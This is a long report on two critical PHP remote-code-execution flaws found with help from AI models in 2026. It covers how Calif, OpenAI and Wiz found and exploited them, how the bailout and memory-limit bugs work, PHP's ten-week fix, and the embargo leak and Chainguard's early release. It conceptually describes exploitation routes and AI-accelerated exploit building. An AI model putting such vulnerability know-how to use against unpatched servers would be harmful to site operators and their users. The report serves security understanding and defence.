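For an attack, Calif needed a way for an outsider to make PHP run out of memory. It also needed an "interruption point", its term for a place in PHP's work where a sudden stop leaves behind something an attacker can use. Within days the researchers had both, which was enough to run code on a WordPress site.

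The researchers kept looking because, as Calif puts it, "the first bug isn't usually the best one". They found two more interruption points, which gave them the reliable exploits against mod_php and PHP-FPM. The earlier attack worked only on WordPress, so the bakery's owner could have ignored it if the site ran on something else. The new exploits attacked PHP itself and could reach the bakery whatever its site ran on.

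The Foundation describes the attack that Ryan A. reported on 11 August as "unconditional", so Calif had probably found at least one of the better routes by then. The researchers themselves seem to have decided to keep searching, and that decision may have mattered as much as the original question.

Calif tells part of the story as a comic strip. In one scene, a researcher dozes beside a robot until the console beeps, then wakes and mutters, "Huh… another bug?" The scene is a joke and poor evidence of how anyone worked, but it is consistent with a division of labour in which the model searches for long stretches and a person judges the results.

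Calif commented more directly on that division on 5 August, while it was still preparing its report to PHP. *The WordPress Chain Massacre* (Ryan A., 2026), subtitled "You can outsource the hacking, but not the understanding," describes a separate project that extended wp2shell. The original wp2shell attack let an attacker run PHP code on a server, and Calif's addition gave the attacker control of the whole machine. Ryan A. wrote that a skilled operator would usually need a few weeks to put such an attack together. Calif did it in under an hour with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

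Calif's researchers had just watched a model do weeks of skilled work in less than an hour, on a problem where they already knew the starting point and the goal.

### Two weeks against two years

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* states in its headline that researchers with AI took a two-year-old bug "that stumped human developers" and had working exploits in two weeks. Two weeks is about right, because Calif reported 12 days after starting. The comparison with two years is less fair, because PHP's developers spent much of that time trying to agree on a fix, and nobody has suggested that they were trying to build an exploit.

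The comparison is partly fair, because Calif found within days the kind of attack that people who knew PHP's engine very well had failed to find in 2024. That difference is striking even if the developers spent only a week or two on the question.

Calif had some advantages besides the model. Its researchers had already spent the spring attacking PHP, and one of their colleagues had written the 2004 exploit. They also didn't have to maintain PHP, so they could spend the whole fortnight trying to break it.

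### OpenAI's report on the same day

The Foundation says that OpenAI's own staff reported the root cause independently of Calif.

Calif and OpenAI independently reported the hazard on the same day, 22 years after Esser had described it. The timing is less surprising given that Calif was working under a programme run by OpenAI and both groups were looking at AI-assisted attacks on open-source software that summer. OpenAI's staff were presumably using OpenAI's models. "Independently" probably means that neither group relied on the other's result, not that the groups were unrelated and used different tools.

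Much less is known about how OpenAI's staff found the problem than about how Calif did. OpenAI's October announcement names Calif and Wiz in its summary of the discovery and describes its own teams as contributing "research, technical support, and coordination". This understates the role of its staff, who reported the root cause on the first day. PHP's advisory credits researchers from all three companies.

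OpenAI's second report came on 18 September, more than five weeks after the first, and described further routes of attack. PHP's developers were already partway through their fix, and the report was useful because blocking only the attacks reported in August might have left others open.

### What Wiz found

Wiz reported on 24 August, 13 days after Calif and OpenAI. It is unclear when its researchers began. Tzadik and colleagues later published what they had managed to do with each of their four bugs:

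- With a use-after-free in the code that tracks the progress of uploads, they ran their own code on WordPress, Drupal and Joomla, three popular systems for building websites.
- With a memory disclosure bug, they read a PHP worker's memory from a distance, whatever software the website used.
- A use-after-free in the backtrace, the record PHP makes of what it was doing when an error struck, let them run code on Drupal.
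- A type confusion, in which PHP mistakes one kind of data for another, let them run code on WordPress. This one was in OPcache, which keeps prepared scripts in memory that several workers share.

None of these attacks needed a login, and Wiz chose the three systems only as examples.

The memory disclosure deserves more attention than it received. An attacker could use it to read other customers' passwords out of the worker's memory without running any commands on the bakery's server or changing any of its pages. Wiz compares it to Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in widely used encryption software that also let outsiders read servers' memory.

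According to Constantin, Wiz used GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Wiz Atlas, apparently an in-house system. The published accounts don't make clear what each contributed. People who wrote that an OpenAI model found PHP2Shell therefore left out a Google model and the researchers.

Tzadik and colleagues write that an exploit had to chain several flaws together and then fit each target's memory layout, which took repeated testing and debugging. They say frontier models were "critical" to making this practical and let them develop and adapt working exploits for several applications "in hours".

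Those hours refer to turning flaws into attacks and moving the attacks from one application to another, not to the time Wiz needed to discover the flaws. The only reasonably clear figure for discovery is Calif's few days.

Wiz also says that demonstrating the attacks took a chain of steps "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve", but elsewhere it says that attackers could exploit some of the flaws "fairly easily". The most likely explanation is that the attacks were very hard to build but easy to use once built.

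Building a working exploit seems to have remained hard after the release. On 27 October, six days after PHP published its corrected code, Wiz had still not identified a public proof of concept that worked from start to finish against an arbitrary target, even though everyone could see what PHP had changed and anyone could pay for a capable model. But some of Wiz's partners had privately shown it exploits that worked on a variety of targets, so the lack of a public one partly reflects people's willingness to keep their exploits private.

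None of the three companies appears to have published what its search of PHP cost or how many attempts failed. Kues's $25 for wp2shell is not a safe estimate, because Kues was attacking WordPress's own code, while Calif and Wiz had to control the contents of a running program's memory.

### Who found which flaw

Calif and OpenAI's staff were the first to report that an attacker could use CVE-2026-109618. The Foundation says that Calif's attack had the same root cause as the memory problem the Foundation's developer had noticed in 2024, and that OpenAI reported that root cause too.

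It is less clear who found CVE-2026-109619. OpenAI credits Wiz with discovering both flaws and Calif with one, which would make Wiz the finder of 109619. The Foundation says the flaw's reporter, whom it doesn't name, ran code on a real-world application under mod_php. That fits Wiz, which demonstrated attacks on Drupal and WordPress under this CVE number. Calif credits all three companies with the pair and doesn't say who found which.

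The Foundation also describes Wiz's August report as "further attack vectors", which makes it sound like an addition to Calif's discovery, while Wiz and OpenAI both present it as a separate discovery. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Wiz's researchers could have worked without knowing of Calif's report. The security team had read that report 13 days earlier and would naturally have seen Wiz's attacks as new ways to reach a problem it was already trying to fix.

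The disagreement over which number covers the upload-progress bug also affects the credit. Wiz lists the bug under 109618. If it belongs under 109619, where Daubois and AndrewMohawk list it, then all of Wiz's attacks that ran code fall under 109619, and only the memory disclosure falls under 109618. Wiz would still have reported both flaws, but it would seem to deserve less credit for 109618 and more for 109619. It isn't clear which number covers the routes that OpenAI reported in September.

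Calif and OpenAI's staff appear to have jointly shown that 109618 was exploitable, and Wiz probably found 109619. Crediting PHP2Shell to any one company would therefore leave out the other two.

### How much of it was the model?

OpenAI called the flaws "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory" and presented the case as AI finding an internet-wide problem before criminals did. It calls the chance to do this the Defender's Window. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman argues that AI models around the world can increasingly automate parts of real attacks, which makes old security gaps easier to find, and that organisations must improve their defences unusually quickly. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its Daybreak programme for defenders with little money.

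Constantin reports that Calif used generally available models, built no special tools, and credited its success more to its knowledge of PHP's history than to the models. Calif also wrote that no model would find every bug from simple prompts, "at least for now".

The companies disagree less than Constantin suggests. A model can be essential to a discovery even if it can't make that discovery from a simple prompt. They differ on whether the model or the researchers' skill deserves more emphasis, and each emphasises what it has to offer. OpenAI sells models, while Calif's reputation depends on its researchers' skill. That doesn't make either company wrong, but their accounts need checking against what happened.

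The best argument for the model is that everything else had been in place for years. Esser's advisory had been public since 2004, and anybody could have asked Calif's questions in any year since. PHP's developers came close to asking them in 2024 but found no attack. Then, between 11 and 24 August 2026, three companies reported working attacks or the defect behind them. The sudden improvement that summer was in the models, not in knowledge of PHP's history.

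The best evidence for Calif's view is that earlier AI audits of PHP, including the Mythos scan, had not found the attack. If a capable model were enough, one of them should have found it before August. Calif had Esser and a better idea of what to ask, but no secret model.

Whether the model or the question mattered more depends on whom Calif is compared with, which is why both arguments can seem convincing. The model was Calif's great advantage over the PHP developers of 2024. Its advantage over other people who ran AI audits in 2026 may well have been the question.

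Each argument also has a weakness. The earlier AI audits may have failed because their models weren't good enough, rather than because nobody asked about the memory limit, but too little is public about the audits to tell. GPT-5.6 Sol, or a version of it, had a part in Calif's discovery, Wiz's discovery and Kues's WordPress attack that July, as one would expect if this model had crossed some threshold of ability.

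But the clustering in August may have other causes. Calif and OpenAI were working within the same programme. The wp2shell attack had also just drawn attention to how much of the web depends on software written in PHP, which may have led several teams to examine PHP itself in the following weeks. Three reports in two weeks are therefore weaker evidence about the model than three independent reports would be.

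The best evidence for settling this would be an account of how OpenAI's staff and Wiz's researchers first found the problem. If either group found it without Esser's advisory, then PHP's history was helpful but not necessary. Calif's claim would look much stronger if both groups had worked from the advisory.

Sabin wrote that the discovery "proves" AI can uncover critical flaws that humans missed for decades. This goes too far for 109618, because Esser had described the hazard in 2004 and a PHP developer had noticed it again in 2024. What people had missed was a way to attack it in modern PHP. The claim suits 109619 better, since nobody has shown that anyone knew of that flaw before 2026. But the discovery of 109619 is less well documented, and OpenAI's announcement gives Calif's find more prominence.

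The evidence is clearest for the work done after someone suspects a flaw. Wiz says models made it practical to build the attacks, and Calif's WordPress project shows a similar saving in time. The models seem to deserve most of the credit for turning a suspected weakness into a working exploit so quickly, although at least in Calif's case, the credit for pointing the model at the right weakness belongs mostly to people.

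That second part may not need people for much longer. On 4 November, OpenAI announced a system that had found 948 flaws in Linux. It used "scout" and "analyst" agents to look for flaws, then confirmed them, judged how an attacker could use them and wrote patches, without people directing it from one flaw to the next. OpenAI also reported that stronger models found more. However, its engineers had designed the system around one well-defined goal, gaining administrator access on Linux, and ran it with a specialised security model. Searching PHP for any way in is a more open-ended task.

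Calif's remark about generally available models also weakens OpenAI's idea of a window in which defenders are ahead of attackers. In August 2026 Calif had no better tool than anyone else could buy, so its lead came from having looked first. Nobody could be sure how long that lead would last, and Amazon's record of an early attack attempt suggests that attackers may not have been as far behind as OpenAI supposed. From 11 August onwards, PHP's developers had to plan their repair on the assumption that somebody else could ask a model the same questions.

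## How the two flaws work and why the fix took ten weeks

Both flaws come from the way PHP used to abandon a request after a fatal error. PHP's engine, the program that runs PHP scripts, is made up of C functions that call one another. When PHP unpacks the bakery's contact form, one function handles the whole form and calls a second to handle the photo, which calls a third to get memory for the photo's file name. Normally the third function finishes, then the second, then the first.

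After a fatal error, PHP skipped all of this. It jumped from whichever function it was running to the code that handled the whole request, and the functions in between never finished. PHP's developers call this jump a bailout. It kept the engine simple, because a function never resumed after a failed memory allocation and so didn't need code to handle one. The bailout was usually harmless, since PHP was about to discard the request's memory anyway. It became dangerous when PHP later used something that an interrupted function had left behind.

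### CVE-2026-109618: a half-finished record

PHP keeps internal records about each request. One might hold the name and size of an uploaded photo and the place where PHP stored it. To create a record, PHP sets memory aside, links the record to the rest of the request's data so that other code can find it, and fills in the details. In some places, PHP linked the record before it was complete and then tried to allocate more memory. PHP's advisory, as Daubois quotes it, describes such memory as "temporarily reachable before it is fully initialized". This is normally safe because no other code reads the record in that brief moment.

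Suppose the request reaches the memory limit at exactly that moment. PHP raises a fatal error and stops the function before it fills in the rest of the record. The clean-up code that runs after every request then follows the link to the record and treats it as valid, because nothing marks it as unfinished.

The unfilled part of the record still contains whatever an earlier task left there, because PHP constantly reuses memory and doesn't normally wipe it first. As in Esser's 2004 attack, the clean-up code may treat those leftovers as an address, and an attacker who can influence them may be able to control what PHP does next.

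The bakery might have the same problem if it wrote its orders on slates. An assistant hangs a used slate on the rail before wiping it and writing the new order. If the fire alarm goes off before the assistant wipes the slate, the closing staff, who work through every slate on the rail, find an old order for forty rolls and bake them. If a prankster had written on that slate earlier, the staff would follow the prankster's instructions.

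Neither the closing staff nor whoever set off the alarm did anything wrong. The mistake is visible only to someone who considers both actions together, which probably helps explain why the flaw was so hard to spot in PHP's code. A function that links a record a moment early looks fine to a reviewer who assumes the function will finish.

### CVE-2026-109619: an address from an earlier request

The other flaw causes damage after the interrupted request ends. A worker keeps some data between requests, including variables that PHP uses to track what it is doing. Some of these variables hold addresses in the current request's memory. Those addresses are valid only while the request is running, so PHP has to clear them when it releases the memory.

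The PHP Foundation says that a fatal error at the wrong point could leave such an address in place. The worker then takes another request. PHP normally resets its variables as it prepares for a request, but according to Barnes's summary of the advisory, the new request could use the old address before PHP had reset it. By then, the memory at that address might hold something a different visitor had sent.

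An everyday analogy is a builder whose customers leave their instructions in a rented locker. The builder keeps a note of the locker's number in the van and throws the note away after each job. One day an accident cuts a job short, and the note stays in the van. The locker company then rents the locker to somebody else. The next morning the builder sees the note, opens the locker and follows whatever instructions are inside.

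CVE-2026-109619 doesn't depend on the memory limit, because other fatal errors, such as a script running for too long, can also lead to it. The emergency advice for the two flaws therefore differed. Removing the memory limit took away the predictable stop behind CVE-2026-109618, although a server that actually ran out of memory could still trigger the old bailout. Removing the limit didn't prevent the other fatal errors that could lead to CVE-2026-109619. Barnes reports that PHP's developers offered several settings that closed particular routes, but said that no combination made an unpatched server safe.

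### The rule that both flaws break

Sebastian Bergmann, who created the widely used PHP testing tool PHPUnit, looked for what the two flaws had in common. He found that both broke the same rule, which is that when a request ends, PHP must not keep any address that leads into the memory the request was using. Bergmann (2026) wrote this rule down in *The wrong crash* for a program to check.

CVE-2026-109619 directly breaks this rule, which Bergmann derived from that flaw's advisory. The rule fits CVE-2026-109618 less exactly, because that flaw can cause trouble while PHP is still cleaning up the interrupted request. But both flaws depend on the bailout, which stops PHP from finishing a record in one case and from clearing an address in the other. PHP's developers also treated them as one problem. The official PHP 8.5.12 changelog, reproduced in The Dev Dispatch's *PHP 8.5.12 veröffentlicht*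 (2026), has a single entry for both fixes, "Avoid state corruption via bailout".

PHP's own tests had not caught either flaw, although there are more than 20,000 test files. The developers also use fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it breaks, and AddressSanitizer, a tool that reports when a program uses memory it has released. Bergmann gives four reasons why these missed the problem:

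- The fuzzing set-up sent one request and then started afresh. An address left over from one request does no harm until another request uses it.
- The AddressSanitizer tests ran on special versions of PHP made for finding bugs. These don't take a shortcut that PHP takes at the end of a request on a real server, and the worst case of CVE-2026-109619 did not appear on them.
- Fuzzing rarely makes memory run out at one particular moment. Bergmann found cases only by choosing the moment deliberately.
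- Under AddressSanitizer, PHP did not release the memory left over at the end of a normal request. The tool therefore had nothing to report when an old address still pointed there.

In each case, the PHP that the developers tested behaved differently from the PHP that visitors reached. Bergmann built a check that looks for forbidden addresses after each request. He ran it on two versions released just before the October fix and the two that replaced them, and it distinguished the vulnerable versions from the repaired ones. This is useful evidence that the fix removed the known cases, though the check shows only that an old address exists, not whether an attacker could use it.

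Bergmann did this work after the release, when both advisories were public. In 2024, PHP's developers had seen signs of only one of the flaws, so it is hard to fault them for not building the same check then. Still, the check doesn't require knowing where a bug is, and the rule behind it would have been just as true ten years earlier.

### Why mod_php was more exposed

The flaws are in PHP's engine, so they affected every way of serving web pages with PHP. Barnes lists PHP-FPM, mod_php, php-cgi, FrankenPHP and LiteSpeed. The warning covered installations that serve web requests. If the bakery also had a nightly PHP script that totaled the day's sales and took no outside input, a stranger would have had no obvious way to reach it.

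The attacks researchers had achieved differed by set-up. For CVE-2026-109618, the complete attack on mod_php worked with default settings and needed nothing from the website's code, while the attacks on PHP-FPM had to go through that code. For CVE-2026-109619, the PHP Foundation reports a confirmed use-after-free and worker crash, and the only full attack it mentions was on mod_php.

Part of the reason is how mod_php ends a request. Daubois explains that it runs PHP's clean-up even if PHP hasn't finished preparing the request. So if memory runs out while PHP is still unpacking a form, the clean-up code works on half-built records. This can happen whatever the site does with forms, even if it has none, because the site's code hasn't started running.

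On PHP-FPM, the known attacks worked only if the site's code did something suitable at the moment memory ran out. The people who reported CVE-2026-109618 considered FrankenPHP and LiteSpeed vulnerable too after studying PHP's code, but Daubois says they had no complete exploit for either.

Because the attack depended on a website having suitable code, sites with unusual, home-made software were better protected than those running a popular system. Millions of sites run the same WordPress code, so an attacker who finds a way through it on one PHP-FPM server has a good chance of using it on many others. Calif's first attack in August had gone through WordPress. A WordPress site on PHP-FPM was safer than one on mod_php, but waiting a week to update it would still have been a mistake.

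CVE-2026-109619 also needs a worker that survives from one request to the next. Some old set-ups start a new PHP process for every request and end it afterwards, which would remove any leftover address. Busy sites abandoned these set-ups because they are slow. They now reuse workers to make PHP fast enough, which also makes this flaw possible.

### Ten weeks from report to release

PHP's developers received Calif's report on 11 August and released the fix on 21 October. Daubois gives the dates in between. They opened the private advisory for CVE-2026-109618 on 27 August. On 25 September they opened a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes that other developers can review. The final version of the change is dated 18 October. So they took about six and a half weeks to get from the report to a formal proposal, and over three more weeks to reach a version they were willing to release.

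According to The PHP Foundation, several people worked on the fix full time, and towards the end they worked through weekends and around the clock. The Foundation says the fix was difficult because the flaws were in PHP's memory management and error handling. Nearly every request uses both, so a change to either affects almost every PHP website in the world.

PHP's developers couldn't simply add checks wherever an interruption might do harm, partly because the checks would slow PHP down. PHP may ask for memory many thousands of times while it builds a single page. An extra check after each request for memory would take almost no time, but together the checks would slow every page on every PHP site. A company with a thousand servers might have to buy more of them.

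The other constraints were compatibility with existing websites and with third-party extensions, which had already divided the team in 2024. The embargo made both harder. PHP's developers normally discuss changes in public, and extension developers can try a new version months before its release and report what breaks. The team couldn't ask them to test this change without revealing that PHP had a critical vulnerability, so it had to work out for itself how the change might affect other people's code.

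The fix also had to cover more cases as the developers worked on it. Wiz's report added some, and OpenAI's second report added more only a week before the pull request.

PHP's developers could have released a narrower fix in August or September by repairing only the few functions that the researchers had attacked, and dealt with the bailout itself later. But PHP's source code is public, and after the WordPress release in July, security firms rebuilt the whole attack within days by comparing the old code with the new. A small repair to PHP would have shown attackers where to look while similar weaknesses elsewhere in the engine remained open. Waiting for a fix to the common cause was probably the better choice, though it depended on nobody else finding the flaws during those ten weeks.

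The preparations outside PHP probably added little to the delay, because OpenAI's partners could do this work while PHP's maintainers were writing the fix. OpenAI says it led a coalition over two months that included maintainers, researchers and security companies, and that its partners prepared protections for websites before the disclosure.

### What PHP changed

The October fix removes the sudden jump from PHP's memory allocator. Daubois explains that the memory limit now works in two stages.

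The old limit has become a soft limit. When a request goes over it, PHP still provides the memory but marks an error as pending. The function that asked for the memory finishes its record, and PHP stops the request at the next safe point. In a running script, that is the next time the script calls a function or jumps to another place in its code, as in a loop. While PHP is unpacking a form, it checks for a pending error between fields. If it finds one, it releases what it has built so far and stops unpacking before reporting the fatal error.

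In the bakery, the assistant would now finish writing on the slate before leaving the building. That is sensible during a fire alarm only if the writing takes a second or two. The delay in PHP must also be short, because a function that kept requesting memory without reaching a safe point could use up all the memory on the machine.

PHP therefore also has a new hard limit. By default, it is twice the memory limit when the memory limit is below one gigabyte, so a site with the usual 128 megabytes gets a hard limit of 256 megabytes. When a request would exceed the hard limit, PHP immediately ends the entire process without trying to clean up, so no code is left running that could misread a half-finished record. The operating system takes back all of the memory, and a new worker can start with none of the old one's data.

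PHP's third option is to refuse the memory request, if the code making it is written to handle a refusal.

This design does much to solve the problem of third-party extensions, which rely on a request for memory either succeeding or never returning. Between the soft limit and the hard limit, the request still succeeds. Beyond the hard limit, it still never returns, but now nothing else in that process runs either. Existing extensions therefore don't need new code to handle a refusal.

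It also limits how much PHP slows down. According to Bergmann, PHP's memory manager checks the limit only when it needs a large new block of memory, because it serves most small requests from blocks it already has. PHP can therefore apply the new limits where it was already checking, though the added checks for pending errors must take some time.

The developers accepted some risk of denial of service, an attack that makes a website unavailable but is far less serious than letting a stranger run commands on the server. A server with 20 workers and a limit of 128 megabytes each used to need about 2.5 gigabytes for its scripts in the worst case. It would now need about 5 gigabytes if every worker approached the hard limit at once. An attacker who can push a request past the hard limit can also still kill a worker, and if that worker's process is handling other visitors' requests, those requests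 end too. The bakery might lose an order this way, or show a blank page where its own code would have apologised for the error.

Daubois points out that Go and Rust programs also normally end the whole process when they can't get memory, and that Go gives a program no way to carry on. C++ is closer to the old PHP, because its programs can jump out of a function that has run out of memory, and the programmer has to make sure that nothing is half built when that happens. PHP's developers had in effect been relying on themselves to do this in every C function that asked for memory. Daubois says no one could keep that up, which is why the fix had to change so many of PHP's files.

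Less is public about how the fix deals with CVE-2026-109619. The two-stage limit only covers running out of memory, and other fatal errors could also leave an old address behind. The shared entry in the list of changes suggests that PHP's developers dealt with the other bailouts at the same time. They didn't find everything, and Arghire reported that PHP's November release completed the fix.

PHP's developers released the fix in four versions, 8.2.35, 8.3.36, 8.4.27 and 8.5.12, because they were maintaining four generations of the language at once. A site can't always move from one generation to the next without changes to its code, so each generation needed its own release. Even an update within one generation included other changes that a cautious operator had to test. The Dev Dispatch counts 90 corrections in 8.5.12.

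PHP's developers had stopped supporting 8.1 and earlier versions, but they made an exception because the flaws were so serious. Barnes reports that they published minimal versions of the fix for 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1 as source code, which operators would have to compile themselves. This was useful to hosting companies with their own engineers, but a small business owner running PHP 7.4 would have needed someone else to do it.

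Linux distributions and the companies that sell support for old versions received the patches in advance so they could have their own packages ready on release day. The final change was dated Sunday, 18 October, four days before the planned release.

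## 20 and 21 October 2026: the leak and the early release

PHP's developers planned to publish the fix on Thursday, 22 October. By that week, many more people knew about the flaws than had found them or were repairing them. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, said close to 100 vendors were working under the embargo (Barnes, 2026, *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*).

### Why so many people had to know

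PHP's developers publish source code, and most site operators install a version that other people have built from it. If the bakery's hosting company uses Debian, for example, Debian's packagers have to build the new source code for their system and test it before the company can install it. Other sites run PHP from a container image, which bundles a program with everything it needs. Docker Hub, a public library of these images, carries official PHP images, and other people build their own images on top of those. Each of these steps adds a delay. Volker Dusch, who worked with the security team on the release, described the process in an interview with Barnes (2026), *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*.

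Attackers don't have to wait for any of this. If PHP had told nobody in advance, they could have started studying the fix on Thursday afternoon, before the bakery's host had an update to install.

Firewall companies and large cloud hosts needed the details too. PHP's team had no direct contacts at some of the hosts, so OpenAI and Wiz approached them.

In August, the PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) had advised keeping details private "until a fixed version exists and users can protect themselves". Most PHP users depend on packagers and hosting companies to meet the second condition. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) adds that the companies wanted patches available at the moment of disclosure because AI models can now produce exploits for new flaws so fast.

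But every additional organisation made a leak more likely. For example, if each of 100 organisations had a 1 percent chance of leaking the secret, the chance that all of them would keep it would be only about 37 percent.

### Tuesday afternoon

The PHP Foundation's account supplies most of the exact times below. All times are in UTC.

| Time | What happened | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|---|
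| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers start to circulate on forums and social media | PHP has two critical flaws that allow remote code execution, with a fix due on Thursday |
| Soon afterwards | The security firm watchTowr confirms the flaws | The rumour is true |
| Later that day | PHP moves the release to 14:00 on 21 October | The new date and the correct severity score |
| About 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake, then deletes it | The attack works on real targets, and some further details |
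| Evening | People post what they present as exploits | Nothing that the Foundation could confirm as working |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes PHP images containing the fix | The fix in compiled form |
| Shortly before 14:00 | PHP releases the fix | The source code of the fix and descriptions of both flaws |

The best-known leak was a post on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. A user called petecooper cited a "reliable source" in reporting two PHP flaws with a severity score of 10.0, and expected an announcement on 22 October at 18:00 Central European time (16:00 UTC). Threat Landscape's *PHP Core RCEs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 Leak Early* (2026) calls this the first public mention.

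The leak may not have been the first. Dan Lorenc, the head of Chainguard, says news was already getting out on Monday. Greig also dates the first rumours to Monday, though the PHP Foundation says the process worked well until Tuesday.

The forum user gave the right day for the planned release but got the time slightly wrong. According to watchTowr, the release was due at 11 a.m. Eastern time (15:00 UTC). PHP chose 21 October only after the leak, but *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) treats it as the original date and the user's date as a mistake.

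watchTowr had not found the flaws, but it evidently knew about the embargo, because it wrote that "we were all supposed to wait until Thursday". Ben Harris, its founder, confirmed within about an hour of the leak that the flaws were real, in a statement quoted in Decipher's *Critical PHP Flaws Disclosed, Patches Out Now* (2026). Until then, a reader could have dismissed the forum post as a hoax. The confirmation gave site operators a reason to prepare and attackers a reason to start looking. PHP's own notice would soon have had the same effect.

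Harris repeated the incorrect score of 10.0 and listed PHP 6, which PHP's developers abandoned before release, among the affected versions. Harris may have taken the score from the forum post. The score may also have been circulating among the people under embargo, in which case the forum user's source had passed it on accurately.

### Why PHP waited until Wednesday

PHP's security team responded with a public notice moving the release to Wednesday at 14:00 UTC, 25 hours earlier than planned. The team reserved the right to release sooner if details of either flaw became public or evidence of active exploitation emerged.

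When the secret got out, distributors were still packaging the fix, and Constantin reports that the Foundation feared that an immediate release would leave many users with no easy way to update. If PHP had published on Tuesday evening, attackers would have had the fix's source code overnight, and the bakery's host might have had to compile PHP itself or wait for Debian's package.

Waiting made sense while outsiders knew only that the flaws existed. At about 20:00, Calif mistakenly published its video of the proof of concept working against real targets. Calif deleted it, but copies spread. According to Greig, the Foundation said the video revealed additional details and "accelerated development" of other people's exploits.

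The video arguably met PHP's condition for releasing earlier, depending on what counts as "details". PHP still kept to 14:00, probably because the distributors' packages would not be ready sooner.

Decipher reported that by late Tuesday, researchers were suggesting that operators without a patch turn off session uploads. This was useful advice, and Calif included a similar setting in its own recommendations after the release. But before the release, attackers could also learn from it which part of PHP to read first. Anyone who recommends switching off a particular feature runs this risk, and can avoid it only by giving operators no advice.

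Poireault reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont used PHP's pre-release builds to correctly predict all four version numbers of the fix. The numbers helped operators who wanted to prepare, and would not have helped an attacker. Agencies were already issuing warnings that night, and some operators took their sites offline before there was a patch.

PHP seems to have released the fix a few minutes early. *AI Just Found a Bug* (McMillan, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article last updated at 13:51 UTC, already reported that PHP had disclosed the problem.

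### The forum user's explanation

By 23 October, petecooper had returned to Hacker News to apologise. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reported that the user had wanted to alert people who plan their updates around PHP's four-week release cycle. Someone who had just done a routine update might otherwise not have looked at PHP again for weeks.

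The user wrote, "At the time of posting, I didn't know about any embargo," and added that their contact had told them there wasn't one. They took full responsibility for the extra work they had caused.

Nobody appears to have confirmed this account independently, but it is plausible, because somebody trying to help attackers would have had little reason to announce the release date to everyone else. The account also implies that the embargo had failed before the post appeared. The contact knew both CVE numbers and the planned day, so they were either under embargo or had heard from somebody who was. Neither the contact's identity nor their reason for thinking there was no embargo is public.

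Tom's Hardware notes that the leaks came from several users, so it is unfair to hold petecooper responsible for all of them. petecooper had not promised to keep the secret and, by their own account, didn't know that anyone else had promised to.

### Chainguard's early release

Chainguard supplies ready-built open-source software, including containers, code libraries and virtual machine images, according to Chainguard's *The trusted source for open source*. Like other distributors, it had received PHP's patch in advance. At 07:41 on Wednesday, more than six hours before the scheduled release, it published PHP images with the fix.

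The Foundation objected that attackers could start studying the fix "in binary form" hours before most people running PHP could install it. A binary is the compiled program that a computer runs. It is much harder to read than source code, but an attacker can compare the old and new binaries to see which parts have changed. The Foundation accused Chainguard of having "disregarded weeks of work by many parties". Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for comment at the time.

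Lorenc replied on LinkedIn the next day, first praising PHP's maintainers and apologising for adding to their stress. According to Barnes's summary of Lorenc's account, several other security vendors in the disclosure group had confirmed by Tuesday night that they were seeing exploits used against real systems. After a video call with several researchers, Lorenc decided to publish and immediately told the group. The images were available to everyone, not only to Chainguard's customers.

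Lorenc gave three reasons. Chainguard had found the bug and built an exploit with little effort, much about the coming fix was already public, and there was evidence of active exploitation. Lorenc also said the guidelines for coordinated disclosure allow an early release once there is such evidence.

Adermann, who wrote the Foundation's statement, replied that Lorenc had misrepresented what happened. "There were no confirmed exploits," Adermann wrote, and the reports in the group's Slack channel described only people "probing, trying to exploit". Adermann also said Chainguard had acted without communicating with the PHP team.

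Both sides agree that Chainguard published earlier than scheduled, and Lorenc calls it a decision, so it wasn't an accident like Calif's video. They disagree about what the other vendors had seen and whom Chainguard told. Lorenc may have told the group without contacting PHP's team separately, but neither side has said exactly who received the message or when. The messages in the Slack channel would probably settle most of this. Many people from other companies must have read them, but they aren't public.

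The disagreement about exploits may be narrower than it looks. The commentator David Pearlman (2026) reports in *The Patch Is the Starting Gun* that Chainguard described the early release as a judgment call after seeing exploitation attempts. Adermann also accepts that people were trying, but attempts don't show that anyone had a working exploit. On whether one existed, the public evidence favours Adermann, since the Foundation says it knew of no functional exploit when PHP released the fix.

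Barnes considers the early release a bad decision and argues that if probing could end an embargo, no embargo would last, because "someone is always probing". That is true of ordinary scanning, but probing for a supposedly secret flaw is more worrying because it suggests that somebody outside the group has learned about it. By Tuesday night, though, outsiders had the forum posts and copies of Calif's video to work from, so the probing didn't necessarily mean that anybody had a complete attack.

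The strongest point against Chainguard is that what it did could help few people. Companies that already ran its images could update six hours sooner. The bakery's host, which uses Debian, couldn't easily replace its PHP with a Chainguard image in the middle of the night, but an attacker anywhere could download one and study it. PHP's notice had also included a condition for releasing early, and PHP's team could better judge when the distributors were ready.

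Barnes therefore seems right about the decision, although nobody has shown that an attacker used those six hours. Calif's video had been circulating for almost twelve hours by then and may have helped attackers at least as much. Chainguard probably drew more criticism because it acted on purpose.

### How much a hint gives away

The first leak revealed that PHP had two serious flaws but contained no technical description of either. Their existence may have been the most useful fact for anyone thinking of searching PHP. Calif's researchers had expected to find nothing critical, and a person with that expectation might give up after a day without results. Knowing that the flaws existed would be a good reason to keep going.

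The other details narrowed the search. The flaws allowed remote code execution, so anyone looking for them could ignore bugs that only made a page fail. The reported score of 10.0 was wrong, but it correctly implied that an attacker needed no login. According to the post, the flaws affected versions as far back as PHP 5, which suggested that the fault was in old code rather than a recent feature.

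An expert could have used all of this twenty years ago too, but few people had the skill to search PHP's engine, and they might have needed weeks, by which time the fix would have been out. With AI models, a search takes so little effort that a rumour is enough reason to start one. A person can set several agents to work in the evening and read their reports in the morning, as Adam Kues more or less did with WordPress in July.

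The best evidence that a hint can be enough to find a vulnerability comes from Chainguard. Lorenc says that on Friday, 16 October, one of the original researchers told the company that something was coming in PHP. That night, Chainguard found the same issue using its own tools and a leading AI model, with a basic prompt to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. It received the full details on Saturday.

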